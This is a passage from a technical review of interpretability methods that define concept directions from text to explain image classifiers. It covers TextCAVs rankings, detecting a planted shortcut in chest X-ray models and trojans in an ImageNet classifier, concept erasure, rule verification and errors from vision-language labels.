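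In the middle layers of a model called UniAR, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts, including 0.47 for happy/sad, compared with about ±0.03 for random directions. It was close to zero for the other three, which were size, depth and left/right. Two other models were also tested. Similarities were as high as 0.51 in Liquid, but in Emu3.5 only colour was clearly above zero, at no more than 0.24.

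The agreement was in the difference between happy and sad, not in the position of either. In UniAR, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Subtracting one pole from the other removes this offset between text and images. An analyst could try the same for other concepts with a natural opposite, for example by subtracting "plain" from "striped".

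Raw vectors can also look misleadingly similar. In UniAR, a random text activation and a random image activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.65 before centring. This is another reason to subtract the mean, as Tokas and colleagues do.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the directions could steer a model's output. They added each direction to the model's activations while it generated an image or text, and used a language model to judge whether the output showed more of the concept. For images, they divided the success rate of text directions by that of image directions. Averaged over all three models, this ratio was 1.12 for size and 0.93 for depth, although the text and image directions for each concept were nearly perpendicular in UniAR. A low cosine similarity to the image direction therefore doesn't prove that a text direction is useless.

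The image direction may be weaker than the text direction. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image directions were poor even at steering pictures, and text directions did better on average. The exception was left/right, where the text direction had almost no effect on pictures (a ratio of 0.08). Visual concept ranking also failed on left/right, so analysts should be especially careful with positions. All three models were trained on text and images together, and the two directions may well agree less in a classifier trained only on images.

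A ranking test doesn't require deciding how large the similarity should be. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) runs one inside models that take both images and text. It counts how often the text vector closest to a concept's image vector belongs to the same concept, which would happen 0.7% of the time by chance. Similarly, in a target model, the example-based direction for "striped" should be closer to the text-defined direction for "striped" than to those for "dotted" or "plaid".

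### A check to run before using a direction

Before collecting any labels, an analyst can test whether a list of concepts suits the images. For each image, Tapli and colleagues take the 100 concepts with the highest standardised scores from a vision-language model, turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and compute the entropy. If all 100 are equally probable, the entropy is ln 100 = 4.61. On the ImageNet subset, the average entropy was 3.66 for concepts that a language model had written for the classes, which is equivalent to an even spread over 39 concepts. For random strings, it was 4.57, equivalent to an even spread over 96 strings.

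The difference was smaller for bird species, where human-written attributes had an entropy of 4.31 and random strings 4.55. The test also doesn't involve the target model, so it can only help discard bad lists.

For the few concepts that an explanation depends on, it is worth labelling some images:

1. Choose a pass mark before looking at any results.
2. Collect at least 30 images with the concept and 30 without it, from the kind of data the classifier will see in use. Where possible, take both from the same classes and similar scenes.
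3. Score the images with the text-defined direction and compute the AUROC with its confidence interval.
4. Do the same with 1,000 random directions. Some will do well by luck, so compare the concept with the best of them and not with their average.
5. Put a few hundred unrelated words and nonsense strings through the same templates, map and corrections as the concept, and compute their AUROCs too. This can reveal a bias that the whole procedure adds to every direction, which random vectors can't.
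6. Fit an example-based direction on part of the labelled set and test it on the rest, to see whether the target model represents the concept.

A reasonable pass mark is an AUROC higher than that of 99% of the random words and 99% of the random directions, with a confidence interval entirely above 0.75. The 0.75 is only a convention, and a medical application may need a higher value. The 99% cut-off matters when testing many concepts, because with a 95% cut-off about five out of 100 meaningless directions would pass this part of the test.

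Thirty images of each kind are enough to detect a good direction but not a mediocre one. If the measured AUROC is 0.85, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.95 with 30 images of each kind, and from about 0.80 to 0.90 with 100. Tapli and colleagues found that score distributions differ between vision-language models, so the analyst should recompute the baselines after switching models instead of reusing a fixed score cut-off.

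These checks all test detection, and the example with (1, 50) shows that detection isn't enough for sensitivities. The difference between the mean features of the two sets of labelled images is a pattern direction, and the analyst can compare the class's sensitivity along it with the sensitivity along the text-defined direction. If the signs differ, the analyst should find out why before reporting either number.

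## Finding what a classifier relies on

An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut only has to test one direction. Often, though, nobody has guessed the shortcut yet, so the analyst has to search a long list of concepts for something unexpected. Text suits this search because adding a concept only requires writing another sentence.

### Ranking concepts by sensitivity

For TextCAVs, Nicolson and colleagues pick a class, compute the directional derivative of its logit for every concept on a list, and sort the concepts from highest to lowest. Someone who knows the subject then checks the top of the ranking for concepts that shouldn't be there. For "zebra", "stripes" and "mane" would be expected, but "safari jeep" would deserve a closer look.

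Because the head is linear, the gradient for class k at the last layer before the logits is its weight vector w_k. The sensitivity to a concept direction v_c is therefore w_k · v_c for every image, and computing it doesn't require running any images through the model. Fitting the map h that produces v_c does require images, but only once. After that, a single matrix product gives the sensitivity of every class to every concept. For 1,000 classes, 5,000 concepts and 2,048 features, this takes about ten billion multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in well under a second. An analyst can therefore type in a concept the classifier might rely on and see the result at once.

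A class can have a high sensitivity to a concept that favours a rival class even more. If "stripes" raises the zebra logit by 0.4 and the tiger logit by 0.6, adding stripes moves the classifier towards "tiger". When classes compete, (w_k − w_j) · v_c is also worth computing for the most likely rival j.

Nicolson and colleagues applied the ranking to an ordinary ResNet-50, using a list of concepts that a language model had written for the ImageNet classes. They show the top ten concepts for each of five classes, and all of them relate to the class. For "bullfrog" they include "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle", and for "cellphone" they include "mp3 player" and "phone case". This suggests that the directions are roughly correct. But the lists give little information about what the classifier relies on, since most of these concepts are other names for the class or things that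 resemble it.

### A planted bias in chest X-rays

It's hard to judge a ranking when nobody knows what the classifier uses, so Nicolson and colleagues planted a shortcut and checked whether the ranking revealed it. They trained a ResNet-50 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with clinical reports, to give separate yes-or-no answers for four conditions and for "no finding". A program had extracted labels for the 368,945 training images from the reports, and a single radiologist had labelled the 1,012 test images.

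For a second, biased model, they removed every patient from the training data who had atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. All the remaining atelectasis patients had a device, so the network could learn to rule out atelectasis whenever an image showed no device. Devices are also much easier to detect than atelectasis. A separate network detected devices with an AUC of 0.92, while the standard model detected atelectasis with an AUC of 0.73.

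The concepts were 5,000 sentences drawn at random from the clinical reports. For each class, the researchers took the 50 sentences with the highest sensitivity and marked which ones related to the class.

| Class | AUC, standard model | AUC, biased model | AUC, biased model on biased test data | Relevant sentences, standard model | Relevant sentences, biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
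| No finding | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The mean AUC fell by only 0.02, which would probably not raise concern. Test data with the same bias would have been misleading, because the biased model's AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on such data, higher than the standard model's on ordinary data.

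The ranking changed far more. The number of sentences relevant to atelectasis fell from 28 to 2 (a share of 0.56 to 0.04), while the number about support devices rose from 13 to 44. The top five were all about devices, starting with "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately" (breathing and feeding tubes). Relevance for the other four classes changed by at most 0.10, so the bias appeared in the class where the researchers had introduced it.

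Nicolson and colleagues labelled the sentences themselves. A labeller who didn't know which model had produced which list would have been more reliable. Relevance is especially open to interpretation, because they also counted sentences that only imply the condition. It is much easier to decide whether a sentence mentions a tube, so lenient labelling can't explain a rise from 13 to 44.

The 13 device sentences in the standard model are harder to interpret. Very ill patients often have both atelectasis and a tube, so the standard model may have learned a weaker form of the same shortcut from unaltered data. The count could also be due to chance. Knowing how many of the 5,000 sentences mention devices would help, because if a quarter of them did, picking 50 at random would give about 12 or 13.

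An analyst usually has no unbiased version of the model to compare with. A result of 44 out of 50 would look suspicious even without that comparison, but 13 out of 50 might not. The planted bias was also as strong as possible, because every atelectasis patient had a device. If only 70% had one, the ranking might not separate the two models so clearly.

### Finding implanted triggers

In a competition, the organisers rather than the method's developers choose the test. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a network so that a certain trigger produces a wrong answer. For example, a fork in the picture could make this classifier answer "cicada".

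One task was to help people recognise 12 trojans. The triggers were small patches pasted into the image, changes of visual style, or everyday objects. Each entry supplied ten pictures or captions per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, TextCAVs came third of four entries. The top two both generated pictures of the trigger, and the winner set a new record.

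The other task was to identify four secret trojans using any method. The organisers kept only the triggers secret, so contestants evidently knew which classes to examine. The triggers were a spoon (for the class "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). The triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images. TextCAVs and the winner of the other task were the only entries to identify all four. Two others found three, and one found only the spoon.

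To find a trojan, TextCAVs has to separate the trigger from everything that normally belongs to the class. A person can do this by reading the ranking, but the automated version uses an ordinary ImageNet model for comparison and ranks concepts by the difference in sensitivity:

D_k(c) = S_k(c) in the trojaned model − S_k(c) in the ordinary model

Suppose the class "drum" has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "drumstick" in both models, while its sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.4 in the trojaned model and −0.1 in the ordinary one. The difference between the models is 0 for "drumstick" and 0.5 for "carrot", so "carrot" ranks first even though "drumstick" has the higher sensitivity. The two models have different features, so each needs its own map from CLIP.

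This works only if a clean model for the same classes is available. The secret triggers also suited a text method, because almost any list of common words includes "spoon" and "chair". Style triggers, such as giving the whole picture the texture of jelly beans, were still hard for every method to find. Casper and colleagues call finding trojans a basic sanity check, because real faults in classifiers won't always resemble them.

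### What sensitivity leaves open

A directional derivative measures how fast a score changes, but not whether the prediction would stay the same without the concept. For example, a classifier predicts "truck" when its lead for "truck", the truck logit minus the highest other logit, is positive. Suppose "wheels" and "metallic" each add 2 to the lead when present, and the rest of the image contributes a fixed amount.

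| Contribution of the rest of the image | Lead with both concepts | Lead with only one | Lead with neither | Role of each concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Not needed |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | Necessary but not sufficient |

The sensitivity to each concept is the same in all three rows. When the rest contributes −1, removing one concept at a time wouldn't reveal the dependence either, because the other concept makes up for it. The analyst has to remove both together.

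Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts on the list are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction when all other concepts are kept. Both must be minimal, meaning that the set would no longer meet its definition if any concept were dropped from it. In the middle row, the abductive explanations are {wheels} and {metallic}, and the only contrastive explanation is {wheels, metallic}.

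With 300 concepts, there are 45,150 sets of one or two concepts, and the number of larger sets soon becomes unmanageable. One search algorithm uses the fact that every abductive explanation must share a concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set while keeping the abductive one would require the prediction to both change and stay the same. Each set found therefore narrows the search for the others. Another algorithm tries the sets found for one image on other images of the same class. The fastest combination took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images.

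Strictly speaking, a set is sufficient only if the prediction survives every possible choice of which other concepts to erase. Checking every choice is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues erase all the other concepts at once and assume that restoring some of them wouldn't change the prediction. This assumption fails for concepts that count against the class. For example, if "tail" lowers the lead for "truck" by 2, then {wheels} keeps the prediction in the middle row only while "tail" is erased.

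The researchers tested the assumption by putting back up to ten random concepts. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and class. So the abductive explanations are sufficient in many cases, but not guaranteed to be. Contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption. If a smaller part of the set were enough to change the prediction, that part would be the minimal set instead.

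### Erasing a concept

To test a set of concepts, Canizales and colleagues map the target model's features into CLIP's space, erase the concepts there, map the result back and apply the target model's own head. They compare three ways of erasing.

Their own method, Ortho, sets the scores of the erased concepts to 0, keeps the scores of the other concepts, and otherwise changes the vector as little as possible. If z is the image vector, C the matrix with the concept vectors as columns, and t the list of desired scores, the new vector is

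r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse. Take two concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart, and an image vector (1, 1). The image's scores are 1 and 1.37. Simply subtracting the part along the first concept gives (0, 1), which also lowers the second score to 0.87. Ortho gives (0, 1.58), which has scores of 0 and 1.37. The price is a vector that lies further from the original.

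SPLiCE, an earlier method, rewrites the image vector as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. The rewriting loses whatever the concepts can't express, even when nothing has been erased. For VGG19, the rewriting alone changed the prediction so often that Canizales and colleagues didn't use SPLiCE on that model.

LEACE, an earlier method, learns a transformation from data that changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. It needs labels for which training images show each concept, so it loses part of the advantage of defining concepts from text unless a vision-language model provides those labels.

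### What the erasure experiments found

Canizales and colleagues studied CLIP itself as a classifier, along with ResNet-18 and VGG19, on RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land, such as rivers and annual crops. They cut their general list of about 1,500 concepts to between 150 and 300 per model by keeping those with the strongest average scores, positive or negative. This worked better than keeping the most frequent words. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing the 150 strongest concepts changed at least 75% of the predictions with every erasure method, but they had to erase 650 concepts to do the same when they ranked them by frequency.

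An image could have more than a thousand explanations, but most of them were rare. Ten or fewer explanations usually covered every image in a group, such as all correctly classified cars. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. The most common explanations also tended to recur when the researchers split a group in half and analysed each half separately. These figures exclude images whose prediction stayed the same when the researchers erased every concept on the list, so they apply only to predictions that the list could help explain.

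The choice of erasure method made a large difference. The table shows the most common explanations for cars that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, with the share of images each one covered. "Low" means that the images scored below average for that concept.

| Erasure method | Enough to keep "car" | Share of images | Erasing it changes "car" | Share of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ortho | Flight (low) | 88% | Drive, with low flight, animal, wild, hunter and farm | 19% |
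| SPLiCE | Wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% | Civic | 47% |
| LEACE | None found in time | – | Wheel, with low barrier | 89% |

"Golf", "civic" and "continental" make sense because they are also names of cars. "Flight" makes some sense too, since a low score helps to rule out planes and birds. Whether "civic" is necessary depends on the removal method. Erasing it alone changed the prediction for 88% of the cars with LEACE and 47% with SPLiCE. With Ortho, the most common contrastive explanation needed six concepts and covered only 19% of the cars. An analyst should try at least two methods before calling a concept necessary.

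Some of the concepts that classifiers appear to rely on seem implausible. For satellite images of annual crops, keeping only "plate" was enough to preserve the prediction for 99% of the images that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, and erasing "tennis" changed the prediction for all of them. Tennis courts and fields are both flat rectangles from above, so "tennis" may stand for a real visual pattern. For VGG19, keeping only "modest" preserved the prediction for 96% of the annual crop images, which is harder to explain. Canizales and colleagues had a language model judge which concepts were relevant, and VGG19 had the least plausible explanations overall. They suggest that poor maps to and from CLIP may be part of the reason.

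When keeping "plate" is "enough", the vector still also contains everything the concept list can't describe. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so a list of 300 concepts leaves at least 212 of them untouched by Ortho. If the rest of the vector already lies close to the boundary, adding almost any direction that points partly towards the class could move it across. Repeating the search with random vectors in place of some concepts would show how often this happens.

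Ortho sets a concept's score in CLIP's space to exactly 0, but the researchers' check of the maps shows that much of the concept can return when the result is mapped back to the classifier's space. In the "horns" test described earlier, the ResNet-18's score after the round trip was 0.65 without erasure. Erasing "horns" in CLIP's space lowered it to 0.42, while erasing "wings" instead lowered it only to 0.61. The erasure was therefore fairly specific, but it removed only about a third of the score. VGG19's score fell by a similar share, from 0.44 to 0.28. If a prediction stays the same after erasure, the classifier may still be using what remains of the concept.

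Canizales and colleagues also tested whether removing a concept from the picture has the same effect as erasing it from the features. They used an image generator to paint over the concepts in contrastive explanations, such as {sea, freight} for ships. Erasing these concepts from the features had changed the prediction, but the classifier still assigned 96% of the edited pictures to their original class.

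Their explanation is that the encoder infers the missing concept from its surroundings, since the edited images still scored above average for it. Another possibility is that the direction for "sea" also responds to ships. Ortho protects the scores of the other concepts on the list, but the list leaves out words that are too similar to the class names. Erasing "sea" can therefore also erase part of "ship", whereas painting over the water leaves the ship intact. An analyst could check this by measuring how much the score for "ship" drops when "sea" is erased. Either way, a contrastive explanation describes the features and doesn't establish that the classifier fails on ships photographed without the sea.

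### Rules that a classifier should follow

Rankings and erasure are ways of searching for concepts that matter. An analyst who already has firm expectations can write them down and test them instead. Mangal and colleagues have a specification language for this, in which the rule that predicted trucks should score higher on "wheels" than on "ears" becomes

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

The scores are cosine similarities between text vectors and the target model's features after mapping to CLIP's space.

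Mangal and colleagues tested such rules on a ResNet-18 that classified 96.7% of RIVAL10's test images correctly. They used 18 attributes and called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, these were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other 12 attributes gave 72 rules for trucks. The ten classes had 522 rules in total.

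The simplest check is to count how often the rules hold on test images. Most rules for trucks and cars held with high probability. Rules involving "text" were an exception for trucks when the researchers used CLIP's own image vectors, and the results through the map were similar. Some of the failures may occur because comparing two different concepts in the same image is sensitive to the modality gap.

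A formal proof goes further than counting, because it covers images that nobody has collected. To prove the truck rule, a program searches for a counterexample, meaning a feature vector f that meets three conditions:

l_i ≤ f_i ≤ u_i for every feature i
(w_truck − w_j) · f + b_truck − b_j ≥ 0 for every other class j
(t_ears − t_wheels) · (W f + b) ≥ 0

A counterexample to the rule must have features within a chosen range, make the classifier predict "truck", and score at least as high for "ears" as for "wheels". The text vectors have length 1, and cosine similarity divides both scores by the length of the same mapped vector, so that length cancels when the scores are compared. All the conditions are then linear, so standard software can solve the problem exactly. Solving it took at most a few seconds per rule. If no counterexample exists, the rule holds everywhere in the range.

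The choice of range can change whether a rule holds. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, the classifier predicts "truck" when f₁ ≥ f₂, and the score for "wheels" minus the score for "ears" is 2f₁ − f₂ − 0.5. At (0, 0), the classifier predicts "truck" but the difference is −0.5, so the rule fails. If real trucks always have f₁ of at least 0.6, the smallest difference is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.6), so the rule holds.

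Mangal and colleagues tested only rules that held on more than 95% of the training images, and they tried several ranges of feature values. When each range ran from the feature's lowest to its highest value among all images that the model called "truck", the solver found violations. Using only correctly classified images made the violations smaller. Dividing the images into groups with similar features and giving each group its own ranges reduced them again. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large violation.

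Two of the 11 truck groups and one of the ten car groups had no violations, but each of those ranges contained only one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. This is partly because setting a range for each of 512 features allows any combination of values within those ranges, and most combinations don't correspond to a real image. A violation may therefore involve feature values that the encoder would never produce.

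A successful proof applies to the real classifier, not just to CLIP. Mangal and colleagues show that a rule holds for the whole model on a set of images exactly when it holds for the head on those images' features. A proof for a range of feature values therefore covers every possible image whose features fall inside it. Their method uses the target model's real head and the fitted map, so the proof remains valid for those two even if the map has errors.

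The proof guarantees only that one number computed from the features exceeds another. It can be misleading as a statement about wheels, because whether the numbers measure wheels and ears depends on the map and on CLIP's text vectors, which the researchers could only check statistically. The proof also doesn't show that the classifier uses wheels. A network that recognised trucks only by their shape could satisfy the rule if its features for truck shapes also scored high on "wheels".

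In one example, the ResNet-18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified its own vector for the image as a plane, but classified the ResNet-18's mapped features as a ship. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces don't align perfectly. But the result is encouraging for explaining the ResNet-18, because the mapped features reflected the classifier's mistake instead of CLIP's correct answer.

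*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), a later paper in this line of research, uses statistics instead of proofs. It builds profiles of how concepts compare with one another on correctly and incorrectly classified images, then measures how far a new image departs from these profiles. This can help locate faults and flag doubtful predictions while the classifier is in use. The method avoids the problem of impossible feature combinations because all the features come from real images, but it guarantees nothing about images outside the sample.

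## How text-defined directions go wrong

An implausible explanation, such as "tennis" for annual crops, may mean that the classifier relies on something odd or that the direction for "tennis" is wrong. Errors can enter at any step between the written description and the final sensitivity. Most don't show up in the numbers the method produces, so the analyst has to look for them.

| Where the error enters | What the analyst may notice | Test |
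| --- | --- | --- |
| The target model doesn't represent the concept | The features barely predict the concept's score | Compute R² for the score on held-out images |
| The vision-language model mislabels images | The top-scoring images share something other than the concept | Compare its labels with human labels |
| The map suits images but not text | Text and image vectors for one concept give different sensitivities | Map both and compare |
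| The map comes from the wrong images | The fit is good on those images and poor on others | Compute R² on the classifier's own images |
| CLIP doesn't encode what the classifier uses | No concept on the list explains much | Predict the class logit from CLIP's vectors |
| The class weights are noisy | The ranking changes after retraining | Retrain the last layer on resampled data |

### Concepts the target model never learned

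Suppose an analyst asks whether an ImageNet classifier relies on the digit 3. Most of the models that Moayeri and colleagues tested could barely tell digits apart, so their features probably contain no usable direction for "3". The text encoder and the map will still produce a direction, and the directional derivative along it will almost never be exactly zero.

Scaling every direction to length 1 makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and the features and concept scores all have variance 1. If the score for "striped" has a correlation of 0.9 with the first feature and 0 with the second, the filter direction is (0.9, 0) and R² is 0.81. If the score for "3" has a correlation of 0.05 with each feature, the filter direction is (0.05, 0.05) and R² is 0.005. The second vector's short length reflects the poor fit, but scaling turns it into (0.71, 0.71). A class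 with gradient (1, 0) then has a sensitivity of 0.71 to a concept that the features hardly represent.

R² on held-out images is therefore worth reporting next to each sensitivity. Oikarinen and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.45 for a similar purpose with trained directions, though they chose that value by hand.

Some concepts can't be learned from images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that lists written by a language model for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which doesn't appear in the data. CLIP's scores for "warm to the touch" will still vary between photographs, perhaps with the redness of the skin. In that case, a direction trained on those scores would represent redness, and its R² could still be high, so looking at the top-scoring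 images is a better test than R².

De Santis and colleagues also measured how well a bottleneck could predict its own concepts on new bird photographs. Concepts written by a language model and labelled by Grounding DINO had an average AUROC of 0.62, and the worst tenth averaged 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Concepts taken from the classifier's own features and named afterwards averaged 0.90. This suggests that many of the language model's concepts had no counterpart in the features. But GPT-4.1 labelled the second set, so part of the difference may come from better labelling.

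### When label errors do harm

Errors in the vision-language model's scores affect both ways of computing a direction, because LG-CAV trains on the scores and a least-squares map to CLIP gives the same filter direction as a probe trained on those scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out which of these errors matter.

Let c be the true label of an image (1 if it shows the concept, 0 if not), c̃ the label from the vision-language model, and ŝ the trained direction's prediction. For linear models with the usual losses, training ends when

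mean of (ŝ − c̃) f = 0

where f is the feature vector and the mean is over all images. The same direction is also the best one for the true labels if the mean of (ŝ − c) f is 0. Adding and subtracting c̃ gives

mean of (ŝ − c) f = mean of (ŝ − c̃) f + mean of (c̃ − c) f

The first term on the right is 0 because training has finished. The second depends only on the label errors, c̃ − c. If the errors have no linear relationship with the features, the second term is also 0, and the direction is as good as one trained on correct labels. Otherwise, the errors move the direction away from the one that correct labels would give.

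Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports "boat" whenever it detects water. Suppose feature z₁ is 1 for pictures with a boat and z₂ is 1 for pictures with water, and both are 0 otherwise. Suppose also that boats and water each appear in half of the pictures, independently. With correct labels, the least-squares direction for "boat" is (1, 0).

Flipping a random 25% of the labels changes the direction to (0.5, 0), which is shorter but points the same way. Now suppose the model instead assigns the label "boat" to every picture that contains a boat or water. This also makes 25% of the labels wrong, but the direction becomes (0.5, 0.5), which responds to water as strongly as to boats. If the logit for a class "lake" is z₂, its sensitivity to "boat" should be 0, but it is 0.71 along this direction scaled to length 1.

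Random label flips shorten the direction because they lower the labels of some pictures with a boat and raise the labels of some without one, which narrows the average difference between the two groups. Errors turn the direction when they depend on the features among pictures with the same true label. An analyst can test for this with about 100 pictures that show no boat, half of them with water. If the model labels 20 of the 50 water pictures and 2 of the others as having a boat, the direction for "boat" will lean towards water.

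This test requires guessing what confuses the model. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this by correlating the label errors with every feature and correcting for the number of tests. They did this for 50 attributes of real bird photographs, with labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (another image encoder). All three models' errors correlated significantly with the features. Labels with 40% flipped at random showed no comparable pattern.

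Human labels can also help correct the errors. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, fitted a Gaussian process for each concept, which predicts an image's label from labelled images with similar vectors in the vision-language model. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, the concept predictions were more accurate than in bottlenecks that relied on the vision-language model's labels alone. The Gaussian process uses the image vectors but not the text vectors, so the image vectors seem to contain the right information, and much of the error probably comes from comparing them with text.

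### An experiment with known concepts

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true labels, so Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset from *Explaining Explainability* (2024) that lets researchers build image sets to test particular properties of concept directions. Each picture in their task shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They took features from a small convolutional network, trained concept directions on four kinds of labels, and then trained a classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.

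| Training labels | Agreement with the training labels | Concept accuracy (true labels) | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy of oracle classifier | Cosine similarity to true direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

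With CLIP's labels, concept accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.98 when the label errors were random. The trained classifier still got 99% of the classes right, because it learns whatever relationship exists between the scores and the classes. If the "striped" score actually rises for blue objects, the classifier uses it to detect blue.

The oracle classifier can't compensate like this because it applies the correct rule instead of being trained on the scores. Under that rule, an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square". If the "striped" score doesn't track stripes, the classifier fails, and a person reading the scores would be misled in a similar way. Its accuracy was 0.54 with CLIP's labels and 0.04 with Grounding DINO's, compared with about 0.03 for guessing.

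An analyst without true labels can only measure how well a direction agrees with its training labels, which is misleading. Agreement was higher with CLIP's labels than with the randomly corrupted ones, although the directions learned from CLIP's labels were far worse. Agreement rises when a direction reproduces systematic labeling mistakes, and falls when it averages out random mistakes and gets those examples right.

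Concept accuracy can also mislead. It was 0.85 for Grounding DINO, even though that detector's directions were nearly useless to the oracle. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector often failed to find the concepts. If the 36 classes came from four shapes, three colours and three textures, for example, each picture would show three of the ten concepts. Always predicting "absent" would then be right 70% of the time, but its AUROC would be no better than chance.

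The cosine similarity to the true direction was close to zero in all four cases, including the one where the directions worked well as detectors, so a low value alone can't identify bad labels. The training method may partly explain the low similarity. The "true" directions came from the ordinary example-based method with correct labels, whereas the directions in the table came from two other training procedures. No run combined those procedures with error-free labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the method.

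Simple shapes on white backgrounds are also very different from the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly the labels perform in normal use. Debole, Passerini and colleagues compared such labels with human ones on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). CLIP's labels were better on photographs than on computer-generated 3D shapes, but still poor. They had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 on the shapes, compared with 0.58 and 0.65 on photographs of celebrities and 0.53 and 0.58 on photographs of birds.

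The same study shows that a bottleneck can do well on a task despite having bad concepts on photographs too. When the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, a bottleneck trained on CLIP's scores reached an F₁ score of 0.99, slightly above the 0.95 of one trained on human labels. But it scored only 0.41 for concept quality, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on human labels. Debole and colleagues call this quality score an AUC, but several of their values are far below 0.5, which would normally mean worse than guessing, so the comparison is more informative than the values.

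Grounding DINO did very well on the birds, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, but its directions had failed on Elements. A labeller that does well on one kind of image may therefore do badly on another.

### Why task accuracy hides the errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their bottlenecks made of random directions on four datasets. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts, whether from labelled images or a vision-language model, did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

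A theorem in *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) explains much of this. If a linear classifier uses only k random projections of d features, its average squared error in reproducing another linear classifier falls linearly as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. With 2,048 features, 1,024 random directions would remove half of the error.

In practice, fewer directions may be enough. If all the feature vectors lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, m random scores are almost always enough to reconstruct each vector exactly. For example, vectors that all lie in one plane through the origin need only two. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to curved surfaces, where the required number also depends on the curvature.

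Restricting the classifier to a few concepts per prediction only partly helps. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of the contributions to a class score. On bird photographs, classifiers using their concepts were more accurate than those using random words when this number was between 3 and 5. At 10 or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even the sparsest classifiers using random words did much better than chance.

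Restricting the number of concepts per prediction fails completely if the labelling reveals the class. The original VLG-CBM assigned each concept to certain classes and looked for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and, using only one or two words per prediction, got close to the accuracy of the unrestricted classifier. If a word can be labelled positive only in images of one class, learning the word is nearly the same as learning the class. The labeller should therefore score every concept on images of all classes.

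### Errors from the map

A map between the two models can distort a direction even if the vision-language model scores every image correctly. Because of the modality gap, a map that fits images well may still handle text vectors incorrectly, and the cycle loss in TextCAVs does little to prevent this.

The choice of images also matters. If every snowy picture used to fit the map shows a ski slope, the map can't separate snow from skis. *Zoom-shot* (2024), which fits linear maps between CLIP and other image encoders, found that extra computation could make up for fewer training images, but that their variety remained a limiting factor. A small, varied set is therefore probably better than a large, uniform one. A map fitted on ImageNet alone suits everyday objects, but there is little reason to trust it on X-rays.

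Directions learned from examples can also lose accuracy on a different kind of image. On Elements, directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on abstract patterns were 98% accurate on new patterns but only 77% accurate on the pictures in the task. The trained classifier still reached 100%, while the oracle classifier reached 21%.

To detect such a mismatch without concept labels, they train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their features. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is

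d = 2(1 − 2ε)

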